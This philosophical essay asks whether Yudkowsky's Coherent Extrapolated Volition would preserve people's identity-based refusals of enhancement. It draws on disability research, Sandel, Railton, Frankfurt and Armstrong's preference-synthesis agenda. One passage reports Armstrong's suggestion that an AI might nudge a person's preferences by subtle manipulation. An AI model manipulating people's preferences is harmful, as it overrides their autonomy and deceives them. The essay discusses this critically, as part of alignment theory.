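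In her 2009 paper, Barnes says that disability makes life harder, and that people infer from this that it lowers quality of life. She replies that they are confusing quality of life in one respect with quality of life overall. Being gay also makes life harder in certain respects, yet most people would not conclude that gay people are worse off, because being gay can also enrich a life and the gains can exceed the losses. She argues that a disability can likewise be a harm in one area and a benefit overall. She does not blame society for all the harm, and she doubts that any amount of social awareness would remove chronic pain.

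Much of Barnes's evidence is what disabled people report about their own lives. An obvious worry is that they have learned to like a bad situation because they cannot change it. Barnes answers that the same reasoning would have us dismiss men's contentment because they cannot bear children, which nobody does. She adds that the worry assumes disability is a bad situation, which is the point in dispute, and that ignoring people's testimony because they belong to a stigmatised group is an injustice. Her reviewers admire the book but think the second answer "cuts both ways", because a defender may not assume that disabled people's preferences are sound any more than a critic may assume that they are distorted.

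The reviewers also point out that becoming disabled is usually hard to adjust to, with no matching benefits from the transition, and that some conditions involve great suffering. They conclude that even in a perfectly fair society, a disabled person picked at random would probably fare somewhat worse than a comparable non-disabled person, though they think this is compatible with Barnes's neutral model.

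If Barnes is right, a person who refuses enhancement need not be mistaken about her own good, so the "knew more" condition would not expose her refusal as an error. But Barnes's view does not give her a reason to refuse. Someone who thinks that hearing and deafness are equally good would be as justified in accepting an implant as in declining it. If she cares whether she is deaf or hearing, she must care for some other reason, such as pride, love of a way of life, or the sense that this body is hers.

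### What surveys of disabled people found

Hahn and Belt's *Disability Identity and Attitudes Toward Cure in a Sample of Disabled Activists* (2004) is the best-known attempt to measure refusal. It surveyed members of ADAPT, an American disability rights organisation whose members practise civil disobedience, and analysed 156 questionnaires from disabled demonstrators at two protests, in 1995 and 1998. Respondents rated from one to seven how strongly they agreed that they would refuse a cure for their disability even if it came as a "magic pill". About 47% agreed, 45% disagreed and 8% chose the midpoint. A magic pill would involve no surgery or side effects and probably no cost, so the question comes much closer to measuring identity-based refusal than the surveys of religious people did.

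Hahn and Belt then looked for what predicted the answers. They built an index of personal affirmation, scored from 0 to 1, from statements such as "I feel proud to be a person with a disability" and "Being a person with a disability is an important reflection of me". With other factors held constant, people at the top of the index scored about three and a half points higher on the seven-point question than people at the bottom. People whose disability began before they were 18 were also more likely to refuse. Attachment to the disability community and trust in doctors made no significant difference.

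Hahn and Belt conclude that a cure threatens a positive sense of self. Their finding fits that reading, but the two measures overlap, since a person who agrees that she is glad to be disabled has already partly agreed that she would not want a cure. The result about community is more surprising, because so many public arguments concern community. It may mean that these activists refused because of their own identity rather than their community. It may also mean only that people who travel to protests together nearly all feel attached to one another, which leaves little variation from which a statistical model could detect an effect.

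Hahn and Belt caution that ADAPT members may not represent disabled people in general, or even other activists. They didn't record the type or severity of disability, and they measured an attitude rather than whether people would take the pill if they had it. They also didn't ask those who wanted a cure why they wanted it, so some may have wanted to escape stigma rather than the disability.

Research with autistic people shows a similar attitude, though less directly. In *Whose Expertise Is It?*, a survey published in 2017, autistic participants rated finding a cure for autism as much less important than non-autistic participants did, with averages of −1.28 and 0.20. About half of the autistic participants explained their rating, and 60% of those wrote that autism is not a disease. One added that they would not deny others a cure if one appeared. The ratings were about priorities for research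 money, however, and someone could think a cure is a poor use of funds and still take it.

Fajutrao Falk, Hellquist and Tammimies (2026), in *A Survey-Based Study Investigating Opinions on Genetic Research Among Swedish Autistic Individuals*, report newer answers, collected in 2020. Of 213 autistic respondents aged 15 and over, 61% worried to a large or very large extent about misuse of genetic research, yet 70% were willing to take part in it. More than 90% of them were motivated by the prospect of knowledge that could improve autistic people's daily lives. The written comments show how someone could both fear misuse and support the research. One person would not want to change who they were and hoped that research would find "new ways to help us, not erase us". Another wrote, "I WANT to keep my autism." The researchers did not ask whether respondents would accept a cure, so the comments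 show that such refusals exist but not how common they are.

### Finitude, effort and the given

Some philosophers have defended limits that everybody shares. In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), Bernard Williams discussed a character in a Karel Čapek play who has taken an elixir and lived for 342 years, the last 300 of them at the age of 42. She has become bored, cold and indifferent, and she refuses another dose. Williams thought death is usually a misfortune, because people have desires that give them a reason to go on living, such as finishing a book or raising a child. But he argued that an endless life would defeat those desires. If the woman's character stays the same, everything that could happen to a person of that character will eventually have happened to her. If her character changes enough to keep life fresh, it is unclear why her present self should look forward to that life.

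John Martin Fischer gave the best-known reply in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994). Some pleasures exhaust themselves, such as climbing a mountain once to prove that you can. Others, including good food, music and prayer, are repeatable if they are suitably spaced, and a life with a varied supply of them need not become tedious. Both Fischer's objection and Williams's argument are partly claims about human psychology. A person who declines an endless life only because she expects to be bored is therefore making a prediction that a machine that "knew more" could check. Williams's argument also doesn't generally support refusing a longer life, since an extra fifty years may come nowhere near exhausting someone's character.

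Michael Sandel's argument in *The Case against Perfection* (2007) does not rely on a forecast about the person's happiness. He thinks the deepest trouble with enhancement is the drive to mastery that it expresses, and the failure to appreciate talents as gifts. He considers parents first. They do not choose their children's qualities as they choose a friend or a spouse, and learning to love a child they did not design teaches them openness to what they cannot control. If people came to see their abilities as their own work, he argues, three things would suffer:

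- Humility would weaken, since nobody would owe her talents to luck.
- Responsibility would grow oppressive, because people would answer for traits that nobody used to choose.
- Solidarity would decline, because the successful would see less reason to share with people who had merely drawn a worse lot.

Sandel also rejects the idea that performance-enhancing drugs are wrong because they make success too easy. Spectators admire effort, he says, but nobody thinks a mediocre basketball player who trains harder than a great one deserves more acclaim. Someone who declines the implant because she wants to earn her memory by hard study therefore has a different ideal from his.

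The Catholic theologians' idea of the body as a gift implied a giver, but Sandel says that an athlete's talent can be a gift whether or not God gave it. Frances Kamm's *Is There a Problem with Enhancement?* (2005) makes the objection that most critics have taken up, which is that nature gives people cancer as well as talent, so being given is no reason to keep something. Kamm also argues that a person can seek an improvement for the good it brings, without caring about mastery itself, and that even a bad motive does not make the act wrong. Sandel holds that medicine differs from enhancement because it restores natural capacities and lets them flourish. His reply depends heavily on the line between treatment and enhancement, which is contested, as the disputes over deafness and height show.

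Nicholas Agar accepts modest enhancement, but in *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) he rejects the assumption that if a modest gain in some capacity is good, a vast gain must be better. He distinguishes the results of using a capacity from the value of the activity itself. People who want only the results can use machines outside the body, such as a phone for looking up facts. Agar thinks the value of the activity itself depends on a human scale. People follow a marathon with interest because they can imagine running it, and they would be less involved in a feat far beyond any human body. Agar would accept Ruth improving her memory for names but would worry about a memory that retains every page she reads.

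Nick Bostrom's *Transhumanist Values* (2003) predates this line of thought but contains an answer to it. He argues that chimpanzees cannot grasp what is good about philosophy, and that humans may likewise be unable to grasp the goods that greatly enhanced minds could enjoy. People may be indifferent to those goods now only because they know so little about them. The comparison is fair, but it shows only that such goods are possible, not that anyone has reason to give up what she cares about to reach them.

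G. A. Cohen's *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011) gives the most general support for refusal. Cohen, a socialist, used the case of his Oxford college, All Souls, to defend a conservative attitude to things of value. Someone who values a thing for itself values that particular thing, not just the amount of value it has. If she would exchange it for anything slightly better, she did not value it for itself. So she has a reason to keep a valuable thing even when its replacement would be more valuable. Cohen allowed that other reasons can outweigh this one, and he did not extend it to injustice, which has no value to conserve.

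This gives Ruth a reason to keep her forgetful, sociable mind, provided that it is valuable, but it doesn't show that her mind is better than the alternative. Critics of such attitudes suspect status quo bias, the habit of preferring whatever already exists. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a check in *The Reversal Test* (2006). They ask anyone who thinks it would be bad to raise a trait such as intelligence whether it would be good to lower it. Someone who rejects both changes must explain why the present level is the best one. Cohen had an answer of a kind, since he never claimed that what exists is best. But his answer commits him to saying that if Ruth had grown up with a perfect memory, she would have had the same reason to keep that.

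### An ideal, or a wish to stay put

Bostrom and Ord's question, asked about a person instead of a policy, is whether she would want the limit if she did not already have it. The answer helps separate the refusers whom the ideal-self clause can cover from those it cannot. Ruth might well say yes. If she had been born with the implant, she could wish to be rid of it, because the plain person she hopes to be does without such things. Duffy, or the Swedish respondent who wants to keep autism, would more likely say that they want to remain the particular person they are, and that they might not have sought out the trait. That can still be an ideal, since a woman can think it right to stand by the body and history she has and admire people who do so.

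Sandel's refuser also has an ideal, but it concerns an attitude rather than a particular limit. She wants to be someone who accepts what she did not choose, so she would accept a perfect memory if she were born with it but refuse to buy one. Many Deaf refusers probably have an ideal of living as members of a signing community. For some of them, deafness is part of that ideal, while for others it is only how they came to join the community. Williams's and Agar's arguments could persuade someone who has no such ideal. She might expect the enhanced life to bore her or mean little to her.

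Cohen's argument is the easiest to mistake for an ideal. On his account, someone who keeps her mind as it is because she is fond of it has a good reason, but that reason concerns her mind, not the person she wishes to become. To hold an ideal, she would also have to want to be the kind of person who cherishes what she has.

Other people are simply content. Elin, who writes the blog *My Blurred World*, has grown up losing her sight and does not want it back "right now". She finds the loss frightening and frustrating at times, but it does not take away her happiness. She adds that she might feel differently if a cure came along. She gives no sign that she wishes to be a blind person, or that she would think less of herself for seeing. The words "were more the people we wished we were" therefore give a machine extrapolating her volition no wish about sight to work from. It would have to settle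 the matter from the rest of the formula, beginning with what she would think once she knew what the cure was like.

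## The case that the clause keeps these refusals

Unlike Elin, Ruth has a settled wish about what kind of person to be. The ideal-self clause looks like good news for her, because a machine that predicts a Ruth closer to her ideal should find her more opposed to the implant, not less. Step by step, the argument goes:

1. The extrapolation improves a person by her own standards. It starts from the ideals she has now and predicts a version of her who lives up to them better.
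2. In an identity-based refusal, declining the enhancement belongs to those ideals. The person Ruth wishes to be does not take the implant.
3. So a Ruth who was more the person she wished she were would decline at least as firmly as she does today.
4. Her liking for a better memory pulls against her ideal. She would change that part of herself if she could, so it would count for less in the improved Ruth.
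5. Her extrapolated wish is therefore to go without the implant, even if on some particular day she says yes.

If this is right, the clause protects refusers in a way that plain obedience cannot. Suppose Ruth forgets a widow's name at a graveside, goes home mortified and rings the clinic that evening. A machine that followed her decisions would book the surgery, but one that followed the clause would take into account that she still holds the ideal her call goes against, much as Fred still held his rule against hatred while he planned to kill Steve.

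Yudkowsky gives some direct support for this. He writes that an extrapolation must climb from "the foothills of your current self", because nobody can ask what someone would count as wisdom if she already had that wisdom. So the machine has to begin with Ruth's present idea of a good person. He also expects people to disagree less after extrapolation, partly because some of their impulses would matter less if they were the people they wished they were. Ruth's call to the clinic looks like one of those impulses.

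The claim that refusing belongs to Ruth's ideal is easier to doubt, because people misread their own motives. Arbital describes someone who campaigns against green shoes and believes he does so out of goodness, until a printout of his emotions shows him how bitter he is towards people who wear them. Ruth might believe that she refuses out of humility and learn that she mostly resents a cleverer sister. The argument covers only refusers who are right about why they refuse. It also doesn't show that an ideal would survive new knowledge, or that a cruel ideal would deserve the same protection as a plain one.

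### Refusals that a person cannot go back on

Frankfurt's early account already supports keeping Ruth's refusal. According to lecture notes from MIT, he held that a person has free will if she has second-order volitions and can bring her first-order desires into line with them. On that view, the improved Ruth is freer, because she wants what the actual Ruth wants to want, and the pull towards the clinic no longer troubles her.

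But a person can take a side half-heartedly. Frankfurt's later work addresses this with the idea of wholeheartedness, which means being undivided about where one stands. A wholehearted person may still have desires that go the other way. Ruth can enjoy the thought of remembering every name and still be wholehearted, provided that no part of what she stands for favours the implant. If she also longed to be a great scholar and had never decided between scholarship and plainness, she would have two ideals, and moving her closer to both would not settle what a machine should do about her memory. The preservation argument is therefore strongest for wholehearted refusers and rather weak for people who waver.

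Frankfurt calls some still deeper commitments volitional necessities. The publisher's summary of *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, the book version of his lectures, describes them as things "about which we cannot help caring", with love as the chief example. They also limit what a person can do. A mother may be physically able to abandon her child and still be unable to bring herself to will it. Unlike the addict who hates his craving, she does not see this limit as an obstacle and would be horrified to lose it.

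People sometimes discover such a limit only when they test it. After her call, Ruth might get as far as the clinic's waiting room and find that she can't go through with it. If so, a prediction in which she happily accepts the implant is suspect, because it describes someone who has lost one of the things that made her Ruth. A machine that reached this prediction might no longer be extrapolating her.

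This reasoning could also preserve attitudes that a person would be glad to lose. Someone raised among bigots may find it unthinkable to eat with people of another race, and may later be glad to have got over it. What a person cannot will today reflects her present psychology, and extrapolation is supposed to predict how that psychology would change. An inability supports a refusal only if she would want to keep the inability. Ruth presumably would, but her inability alone does not show this.

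### An adviser with a better mind

The phrase "thought faster" caused trouble for Ruth earlier because it makes the machine consult a version of her with something like the enhanced mind she turned down. That version may like her new mind very much, but she would not necessarily recommend it.

Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) draws the relevant distinction while trying to explain what makes something good for a particular person. Railton imagines giving an ordinary individual, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and full knowledge of himself and his circumstances. The result is A+, who makes no mistakes about how to get what he wants. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ found himself back in A's actual condition, rather than what A+ wants for himself.

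His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable abroad and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, so he would want to drink clear fluids if he were in Lonnie's place. Lonnie-Plus is not thirsty himself, and what he would like to drink in his own situation is irrelevant.

Railton explains in a footnote why he puts the question this way. A+ already knows everything, so he presumably doesn't want more information for himself, but he might well want A to seek more. The blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) presents the adviser form as Railton's way to avoid the conditional fallacy, the mistake of defining something by what would be true in imagined conditions when those conditions would themselves change the thing in question. We would commit it if we decided whether Lonnie should learn anything by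 asking what an all-knowing Lonnie wants to learn. We would seem to commit it again if we decided whether Ruth should have an enhanced mind by asking whether an enhanced Ruth wants one.

Ruth-Plus can therefore recommend an unenhanced life without contradicting herself, just as a woman who knows how a detective story ends can want her son to read it without being told. Ruth-Plus knows what perfect recall is like, but she also knows how Ruth would feel after the operation, what it would do to her standing in church, and how much of her kindness comes from needing help with names. She might conclude that if she were Ruth again, she would want to keep forgetting.

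Several details of Railton's account favour people who refuse. He improves A's knowledge, imagination and choice of means, but not A's character. The facts that settle Lonnie's interests include his existing tastes and his ability to acquire new ones, so Ruth's attachments count from the start. Railton also accepts that people may be "put together" so that they need rather unappetising things to flourish, and he does not exclude those things from their good merely because others find them repellent. A forgetful life is hardly repellent, but some enthusiasts for enhancement would find it a waste. On Railton's view, their distaste does not count against its being good for the person who lives it.

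The adviser form doesn't guarantee that Ruth-Plus will side with Ruth. Lonnie-Plus knows how distasteful Lonnie would find the clear fluids and recommends them anyway. Ruth is protected because her refusal, unlike Lonnie's craving, expresses the kind of person she wants to be. If it turned out to be more like a craving, Ruth-Plus could overrule it, as Lonnie-Plus overrules Lonnie's.

Ruth-Plus may also be a poor judge. Railton admits that A+ may be psychologically unable to set aside his own desires when he imagines being A, and that giving people the powers they would need to judge their interests may disturb those interests. He calls this a measurement problem and urges caution. A mind that forgets nothing could easily underrate the comforts of forgetting. But Railton thinks clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances. Lonnie-Plus's wants respond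 to those facts and don't make the fluids good for him. If the same holds for Ruth, a machine could correct for Ruth-Plus's bias by checking the advice against the facts of Ruth's life.

*An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang 2025) offers a case against Railton that also strengthens Ruth's position. David is miserable in a foreign city and doesn't know there is a music festival near his flat. With full information he would become a music lover and would want his actual self to go. But the actual David may not care for music at all, and Zhuang finds it counterintuitive that an evening he would not enjoy is good for him. By the same reasoning, Ruth-Plus's delight in remembering every page does not make remembering every page good for a Ruth who would not share that delight.

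Zhuang uses the case to pose a trilemma. If observers cannot know what the idealised David would choose, then what is good for David comes down to what he thinks is good for him, and the account is circular. If they can know, and David's present love of music explains why the festival is good for him, then his good depends on what he already happens to want, and Railton wanted it to be independent of that. If the explanation is instead a love of music that he has only in the idealised condition, it gives the actual David no reason to go. This is a serious difficulty for a theory that aims to find objective facts about value, but it matters less to Yudkowsky, who offers CEV as an extrapolation from what people already care about. A defender of Ruth can therefore accept that the result depends on her present ideals. But those ideals come from limited experience. Ruth has never had a perfect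 memory, and Zhuang notes that some musicians describe their first encounter with music as amazing, though they had known nothing about it beforehand.

Yudkowsky's formula does not settle whether the improved person wishes for herself or for the person she came from. His remarks on remote future selves fit the second reading, in which she acts as an adviser. He lets those selves call out "Wait! Stop!" to people now, but he doubts that their love of cheesecake is a reason for people now to fill their own lives with it. Writing the adviser's question into the clause would help anyone who wants it to protect refusers.

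### What the 2004 essay offers a refuser

The phrase "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" protects Ruth more directly, since it lets her exclude desires from the calculation. The machine checks whether Fred wants a given desire included before it works out his volition. The ideal-self clause would only weaken Ruth's liking for a better memory, but under this rule she could have the machine leave that liking out.

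It is less clear whether the present Ruth or the improved one decides what to exclude. Yudkowsky's sample question, whether Fred *wants* the desire included, suggests the present one, but his general rule is about what someone *would* want included, which could mean the improved one. The improved Ruth might keep the liking for memory and exclude the scruple. The rule also covers only desires and aspects of personality. Ruth may object instead to the machine consulting a version of her who thinks with more neurons, and the rule as Yudkowsky states it doesn't clearly let her exclude that.

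Some refusers may not want a machine to extrapolate them at all. An Amish woman who thinks her will should yield to God and her church, or a Catholic who thinks only God knows her true name, could find this presumptuous. Yudkowsky considered a similar objection. If the machine learned to predict people and then predicted that they "wouldn't want to be predicted by a mere machine without an immortal soul", he expected the attempt to fail early, visibly and harmlessly. He thought this needed no special rule, because a process that does what people want would stop if they wanted it to. More generally, if people's extrapolated wishes were against acting on extrapolated wishes, the system would replace itself or shut down in an orderly way.

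This protects an individual refuser less than it seems to, because Yudkowsky describes what happens if humanity objects but gives no procedure for one woman who objects when her neighbours do not. The natural extension would be for the machine to drop its model of her and let her decisions stand, but he does not propose it. The machine also has to predict her to detect her objection to being predicted, so it has already done what she objects to.

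The essay's best-known safeguard is that preventing something takes less agreement than steering people towards one particular outcome. Yudkowsky wanted the process to be "conservative about saying 'yes', and listen carefully for 'no'". A "no" may also come from much more distant future selves than a "yes". So a distant future Ruth could hardly get the implant fitted, but she could do a great deal to stop the operation if she foresaw that she would bitterly regret it.

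Someone could try to reverse this argument by calling forgetfulness a harm that the implant prevents. Yudkowsky's cheesecake example suggests a limit to that move. Future selves with an incomprehensible love of cheesecake probably have good grounds to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes, but not to make them eat more. By analogy, a distant Ruth who treasured memory could stop the present Ruth from wiping memories she already has, but could not insist on extra capacity. The asymmetry therefore protects the starting point, whatever it is, so the same rule would count against a Ruth who had grown up with the implant and wanted it removed.

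### The rules Yudkowsky made optional

Yudkowsky took some of this back partway through the essay, when he moved the asymmetry and other rules out of the starting procedure and made them optional.

He worried that if every large change needed near-unanimous support, the programmers' first attempt might stay in force indefinitely, mistakes included. He wanted a sufficiently strong majority to be able to rewrite the procedure entirely, without first compromising with everyone who preferred the old one. He thought the rules might still appear in the starting procedure, provided that they did not obstruct it. He also had general reasons for keeping extra rules out, since they are complicated, are guesses, and may be hard to remove once added.

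A second rule that refusers would have welcomed is also optional. Yudkowsky imagined that humanity's extrapolated wishes would lead to a small set of background rules for the world instead of optimising every detail of people's lives. A machine following that rule would probably not interfere with Ruth's memory either way.

The change does not abolish these protections. Yudkowsky required a decent starting procedure to be able to work out rules of this kind for itself, so caution about "yes" would return if people's extrapolated wishes favoured it. But Ruth would then have the protection because improved people wanted her to have it, and she could lose it if they wanted otherwise. When he argues that nobody should expect the future to look comfortable from here, Yudkowsky lists developments that might horrify people today, including that "everyone will be uploaded whether they like it or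 not", meaning that their minds would be transferred to computers. He uses the example to argue that the past should not automatically have a veto over the future, not to predict or recommend forced uploading. His argument is a reason to doubt that a refusal made now will bind what comes later.

The starting procedure still includes the protections in the formula itself, which are the ideal-self clause and the right to have some desires left out. The harmless failure remains too, since Yudkowsky treated it as a consequence of the procedure and not as an added rule. The preservation argument does not need the asymmetry, but without it Ruth has no further protection if a machine gets her ideal wrong.

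### Giving identity a weight of its own

In CEV, Ruth's sense of who she is goes into the model along with everything else she cares about. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong published a research agenda that treats wishes about who one is separately. *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode, describes the agenda as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a machine infers what people want. People supply the right assumptions and the machine does most of the inferring.

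Armstrong's goal was a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome, for one person at roughly one moment. He proposed to build it from partial preferences, which are comparisons people make in their heads between situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich and being poor. He put identity preferences in a separate class. His example is a person who wants to understand black holes herself, rather than just wanting someone to understand them. Ruth's wish to be a plain person, whatever other people do with their memories, fits this class well. A student's wish to learn a poem by effort fits too, since Armstrong thought preferences about how one achieves something were probably a special kind of identity preference.

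Armstrong suspected that identity preferences were more fragile than preferences about the world, and suggested combining them with a smooth minimum, which stays close to the lowest score, instead of adding them up. The difference could decide Ruth's case. Suppose a machine scores her out of ten on three things she wants to be: attentive, useful and plain. With the implant she gets 9, 9 and 1, and without it 6, 6 and 6. Adding the scores narrowly favors the implant, 19 to 18. One common smooth minimum, −ln(e^−a + e^−b + e^−c), strongly favors refusal, giving about 1.0 with the implant and 4.9 without. Under addition, enough usefulness can make up for the loss of her plainness, whereas a smooth minimum makes that very difficult. Armstrong offered the smooth minimum only as a possibility, and said that the person's own sense of how her preferences trade off should ultimately settle the matter.

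Armstrong also gave a role to meta-preferences, his term for preferences about preferences, which raise or lower the weight of the desires beneath them. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a sympathetic reply, describes the method as sorting preferences by level and combining them from the top down, revising the procedure after each level. So Ruth's wish not to want a better memory would take effect before the machine weighed her desire for one. But higher-level preferences don't always prevail. In Armstrong's example, a vague desire to live up to some formal standard of behaviour need not override a strong love for a particular person. A lukewarm member of Ruth's church could therefore end up with the implant. That seems right on the preservation argument, because a lukewarm refusal expresses only a weak ideal.

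The agenda is also more favorable to refusers than CEV is in another way. Armstrong distrusted definitions that depend on a person reflecting for a very long time, because her values may drift. He relied instead on short hypothetical questions that would leave her state of mind much as it was. Ruth's refusal would not need the approval of a version of herself who had grown up for another fifty years, although Armstrong would still remove preferences that rested on factual mistakes.

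Armstrong found it harder to deal with words that become difficult to apply in unfamiliar conditions, such as "natural". He proposed replacing "natural" with its usual associations, such as healthy, traditional and non-polluting, which carry over better to new situations. Someone who refuses an implant because she wants a natural memory might then find that a healthy and non-polluting implant satisfied most of her preference. Armstrong recognised that this would not work for some versions of the preference, depending on whether the person objects to a specific technique or to that general kind of engineering.

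Armstrong also saw that people tend to reject values because somebody has imposed them. If an AI told a person what she really preferred, she would almost inevitably answer "no!" He suggested that involving her in the construction might win her over. He even suggested that, if people were confident that the result was safe, they might want the AI to nudge her preferences towards it by subtle manipulation. For a refuser who objects to a machine having the say, such manipulation would be much worse than Yudkowsky's harmless failure. Armstrong gave his route only a somewhat better than 10% chance of leading to a safe AI.

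More recent work on aligning AI systems makes similar distinctions on a smaller scale. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats human preferences as layered and allows the layers to conflict. One layer consists of lasting commitments, including identities and preferences about which motives should govern action. The paper cites psychological research in which people steadily keep to actions that fit who they think they are. This matters to the preservation argument because it suggests that refusals like Ruth's can be stable features of a person and not just moods. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) makes a related argument that values and preferences form a hierarchy, and that it is a mistake to treat all human feedback alike, whether it reflects a deep moral commitment or a surface preference. A system that made this mistake would give equal weight to Ruth's refusal and her evening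 call to the clinic.

Neither distinction settles how much weight a machine should give the deeper layer, and Ruth may not know either. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes to find out through conversation. It draws on research suggesting that people often form their preferences by reflecting on a new situation, and it uses a language model to question them until they can state their values clearly enough to guide an AI system. Ruth could then explain in her own words how the implant differs from a notebook, and a machine would not have to predict her answer. Armstrong's worry about questioning applies here too, since a question can create a preference that the person did not have before. If a machine kept asking Ruth whether a good neighbour would remember names, she might eventually say yes.

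## The case that refusers' own ideals lead to enhancement

Saying yes would not have to be a mistake for Ruth, because she wants to be a good neighbour and good neighbours remember names. The preservation argument treats refusing as part of her ideal, but her ideal has other parts. If asked what kind of woman she hopes to become, she would probably mention patience, wisdom and faithfulness long before implants. Plenty of people who have never thought about enhancement would give the same answer.

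Suppose the clinic now offers a second device, which would make Ruth patient and is safe, free and reversible. Ruth looks after her father, who asks the same question a dozen times a day, and by evening she snaps at him. She is ashamed of this and prays for patience. The device would bring her closer to the woman she wishes she were, so the ideal-self clause seems to count in its favour, and her scruple about devices seems to keep her from becoming that woman. On this view, an improved Ruth would drop the scruple, just as a young man who gives up dancing to become devout may no longer see any harm in it once he is devout.

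Railton's idea of an adviser supports Ruth's refusal less here than it did with the memory implant. Ruth-Plus is already patient and has no use for the device, but she loves her father and knows how he looks when Ruth shouts. If she imagined being Ruth again, she might well want the patience tomorrow rather than in twenty years.

But the ideal Ruth may be patient without approving of this way of becoming patient, just as someone may wish to be rich without approving of every way of getting money. A defender of enhancement has to show that refusers' ideals favour the means as well as the result.

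### Better reasoning and a life of one's own

One argument that refusers' own ideals lead to enhancement starts from autonomy, roughly a person's ability to govern her own life. In *Autonomy and Enhancement*, Schaefer, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) answer critics who think that genetic enhancement violates the autonomy of the children it produces. They reply that people can enhance autonomy itself. Because philosophers disagree about what autonomy is, the paper focuses on reasoning, a feature that most mainstream accounts share. Reasoning here means logical competence, comprehension (including the avoidance of false beliefs) and critical analysis. They claim that better reasoning generally increases autonomy, though they don't claim that autonomy consists only of reasoning.

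On the hierarchical account, which grew out of Frankfurt's work, a person is autonomous when her first-order and second-order desires cohere. An addict who hates her addiction needs reasoning to notice that her craving conflicts with her wish to stop, to understand that the wish matters more, and to compare ways of making the craving fit that wish. Other accounts centre on a unified plan of life, which reasoning helps a person form and carry out.

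Schaefer and colleagues also point to experiments on conformity. Solomon Asch showed that people will give obviously false answers about the length of lines when their peers do, and follow-up studies found that more intelligent people conformed less. The follow-up studies compared people who already differed in intelligence, so they are only indirect evidence about what enhancing one person would do.

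A refuser usually cares that her refusal is her own and not a habit she picked up from her neighbours. If better reasoning would make it more fully hers, she has a reason of her own to want better reasoning. Schaefer and colleagues argue that better reasoning would help even someone who values a life without complex choices, because she could work out how to simplify her life most effectively. Ruth could fairly object that a simple life planned by an enhanced mind isn't the simple life she wants.

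Their argument supports the memory implant only weakly. They think better memory can help people understand the world and themselves, but that recalling obscure terms has little to do with autonomy, on many accounts of it. They concede that enhancing some functions beyond a certain point may compromise autonomy, citing the psychologist Alexander Luria's study of a man with a vast memory. A device that retained every page Ruth read might have this effect.

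On the hierarchical account, better reasoning serves whichever desire a person endorses. It helps the addict stop because she endorses her wish to stop. Ruth endorses her wish to remain unenhanced, so enhancing her reasoning would make her unusually good at refusing further enhancement, even though she would already have accepted one. Someone could accept this odd result, but it means that the gain in autonomy does not by itself change what Ruth wants.

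Resistance to conformity may not even be a gain for an Amish woman, whose ideal is to yield to her church. Schaefer and colleagues hold that the main options greater autonomy closes off are objectionable anyway, such as joining a community that is manipulative or disvalues reasonable thought. She could answer that her church distrusts pride rather than thought, and that she chose it as an adult. But she has promised to give way to her district even when she disagrees, and she might find that promise harder to keep if she were much better at holding out against others. Her ideal therefore gives her a reason to avoid this enhancement. Anyone who tells her she ought to value independence more is applying an outside standard, which the ideal-self clause does not allow.

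Schaefer and colleagues do not propose to override people like her. They say that differences in autonomy do not justify differences in paternalism, and that the remedy for diminished autonomy is to help people decide better for themselves. One policy they suggest is encouraging people to enhance themselves voluntarily.

They close with a suggestion that comes nearer to Ruth's own ideals. If someone objects that enhancement threatens a certain value, the objection loses its force against biomedical means that promote that value. Sandel, for example, thinks enhancement offends against humility, but they write that he would find it far more difficult to reject enhancements that made people humbler and more appreciative of life as a gift. They admit in a footnote that this only removes an objection and doesn't yet give a reason to enhance. Ruth, however, already longs to be humble, so she may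 have the reason. Seeking humility through enhancement does seem odd, since it looks like the very drive to mastery that Sandel deplores. But becoming humbler could also end her desire for further enhancement.

### Where the wording leads

In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky connects the wish to be better with some of his strangest outcomes. If a machine extrapolates that wish far enough, he writes, it may end up with a "Power", or something else "too powerful and alien" for the present person to comprehend. Ruth could get there by steps that each look harmless. She wishes to be wiser, and the wiser Ruth wishes to be wiser still, by a standard of wisdom that has since changed. Yudkowsky describes a process like this, in which the machine works out what definition of wisdom a person would choose if she knew more, then what definition that wiser self would choose, while tracking the growing distance.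 Nothing in the procedure guarantees that plainness will remain at the end.

Besides forced uploading, Yudkowsky imagines that later generations might condemn some present customs as crimes. One is not knowing the basic laws of physics, which suggests that people might come to see an unimproved mind as a wrong done to its owner. Another is buying mass-manufactured tools, and some plain-living churches would welcome that condemnation.

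None of these possibilities proves that the clause would eliminate refusals. Even if the improved Ruth were a Power, she might not want the present Ruth to become one. His own advice for humanity after superintelligence arrives is "Take it sloooow", and he jokingly accepts the label "neanderthal conservative".

Arbital's rewording is worse for refusers. It has the machine work out what we would want if we "knew ourselves perfectly and had better self-control or self-modification ability". The 2004 wording directs the machine to a person's wishes about who to be, but under the new wording those wishes count only if she would still hold them once she had the new powers. The power to modify oneself is also an enhancement by any ordinary definition. "Thought faster" had already given the modelled Ruth a mind that the real Ruth turned down, and now she can also change her own character at will.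 She might leave that power unused. But the real Ruth keeps her resolve partly by staying away from the clinic, while the modelled Ruth would always have the means to change herself.

Arbital acknowledges that greater self-control raises questions about "which parts of the self normatively get to control which other parts". The 2004 clause gave Ruth an answer, because the part in control was the one she wished were in control. Without that answer, a machine could put her scruple above her liking for the implant, or her ambition to be useful above her scruple, and call either result self-control.

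Refusers still have some defence. Ruth lacked self-control on the evening she rang the clinic, and the "or" in Arbital's phrase allows a machine to give her that without the power to redesign herself. Arbital also discusses how to help someone whose preferences about pizza are circular, and it lists giving a vegetarian pepperoni because it would taste best to her as an unhelpful answer. In that example, a commitment outranks a pleasure. But patience with an ailing father is a much stronger reason to give up a commitment than the taste of pepperoni.

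### What people want to change about themselves

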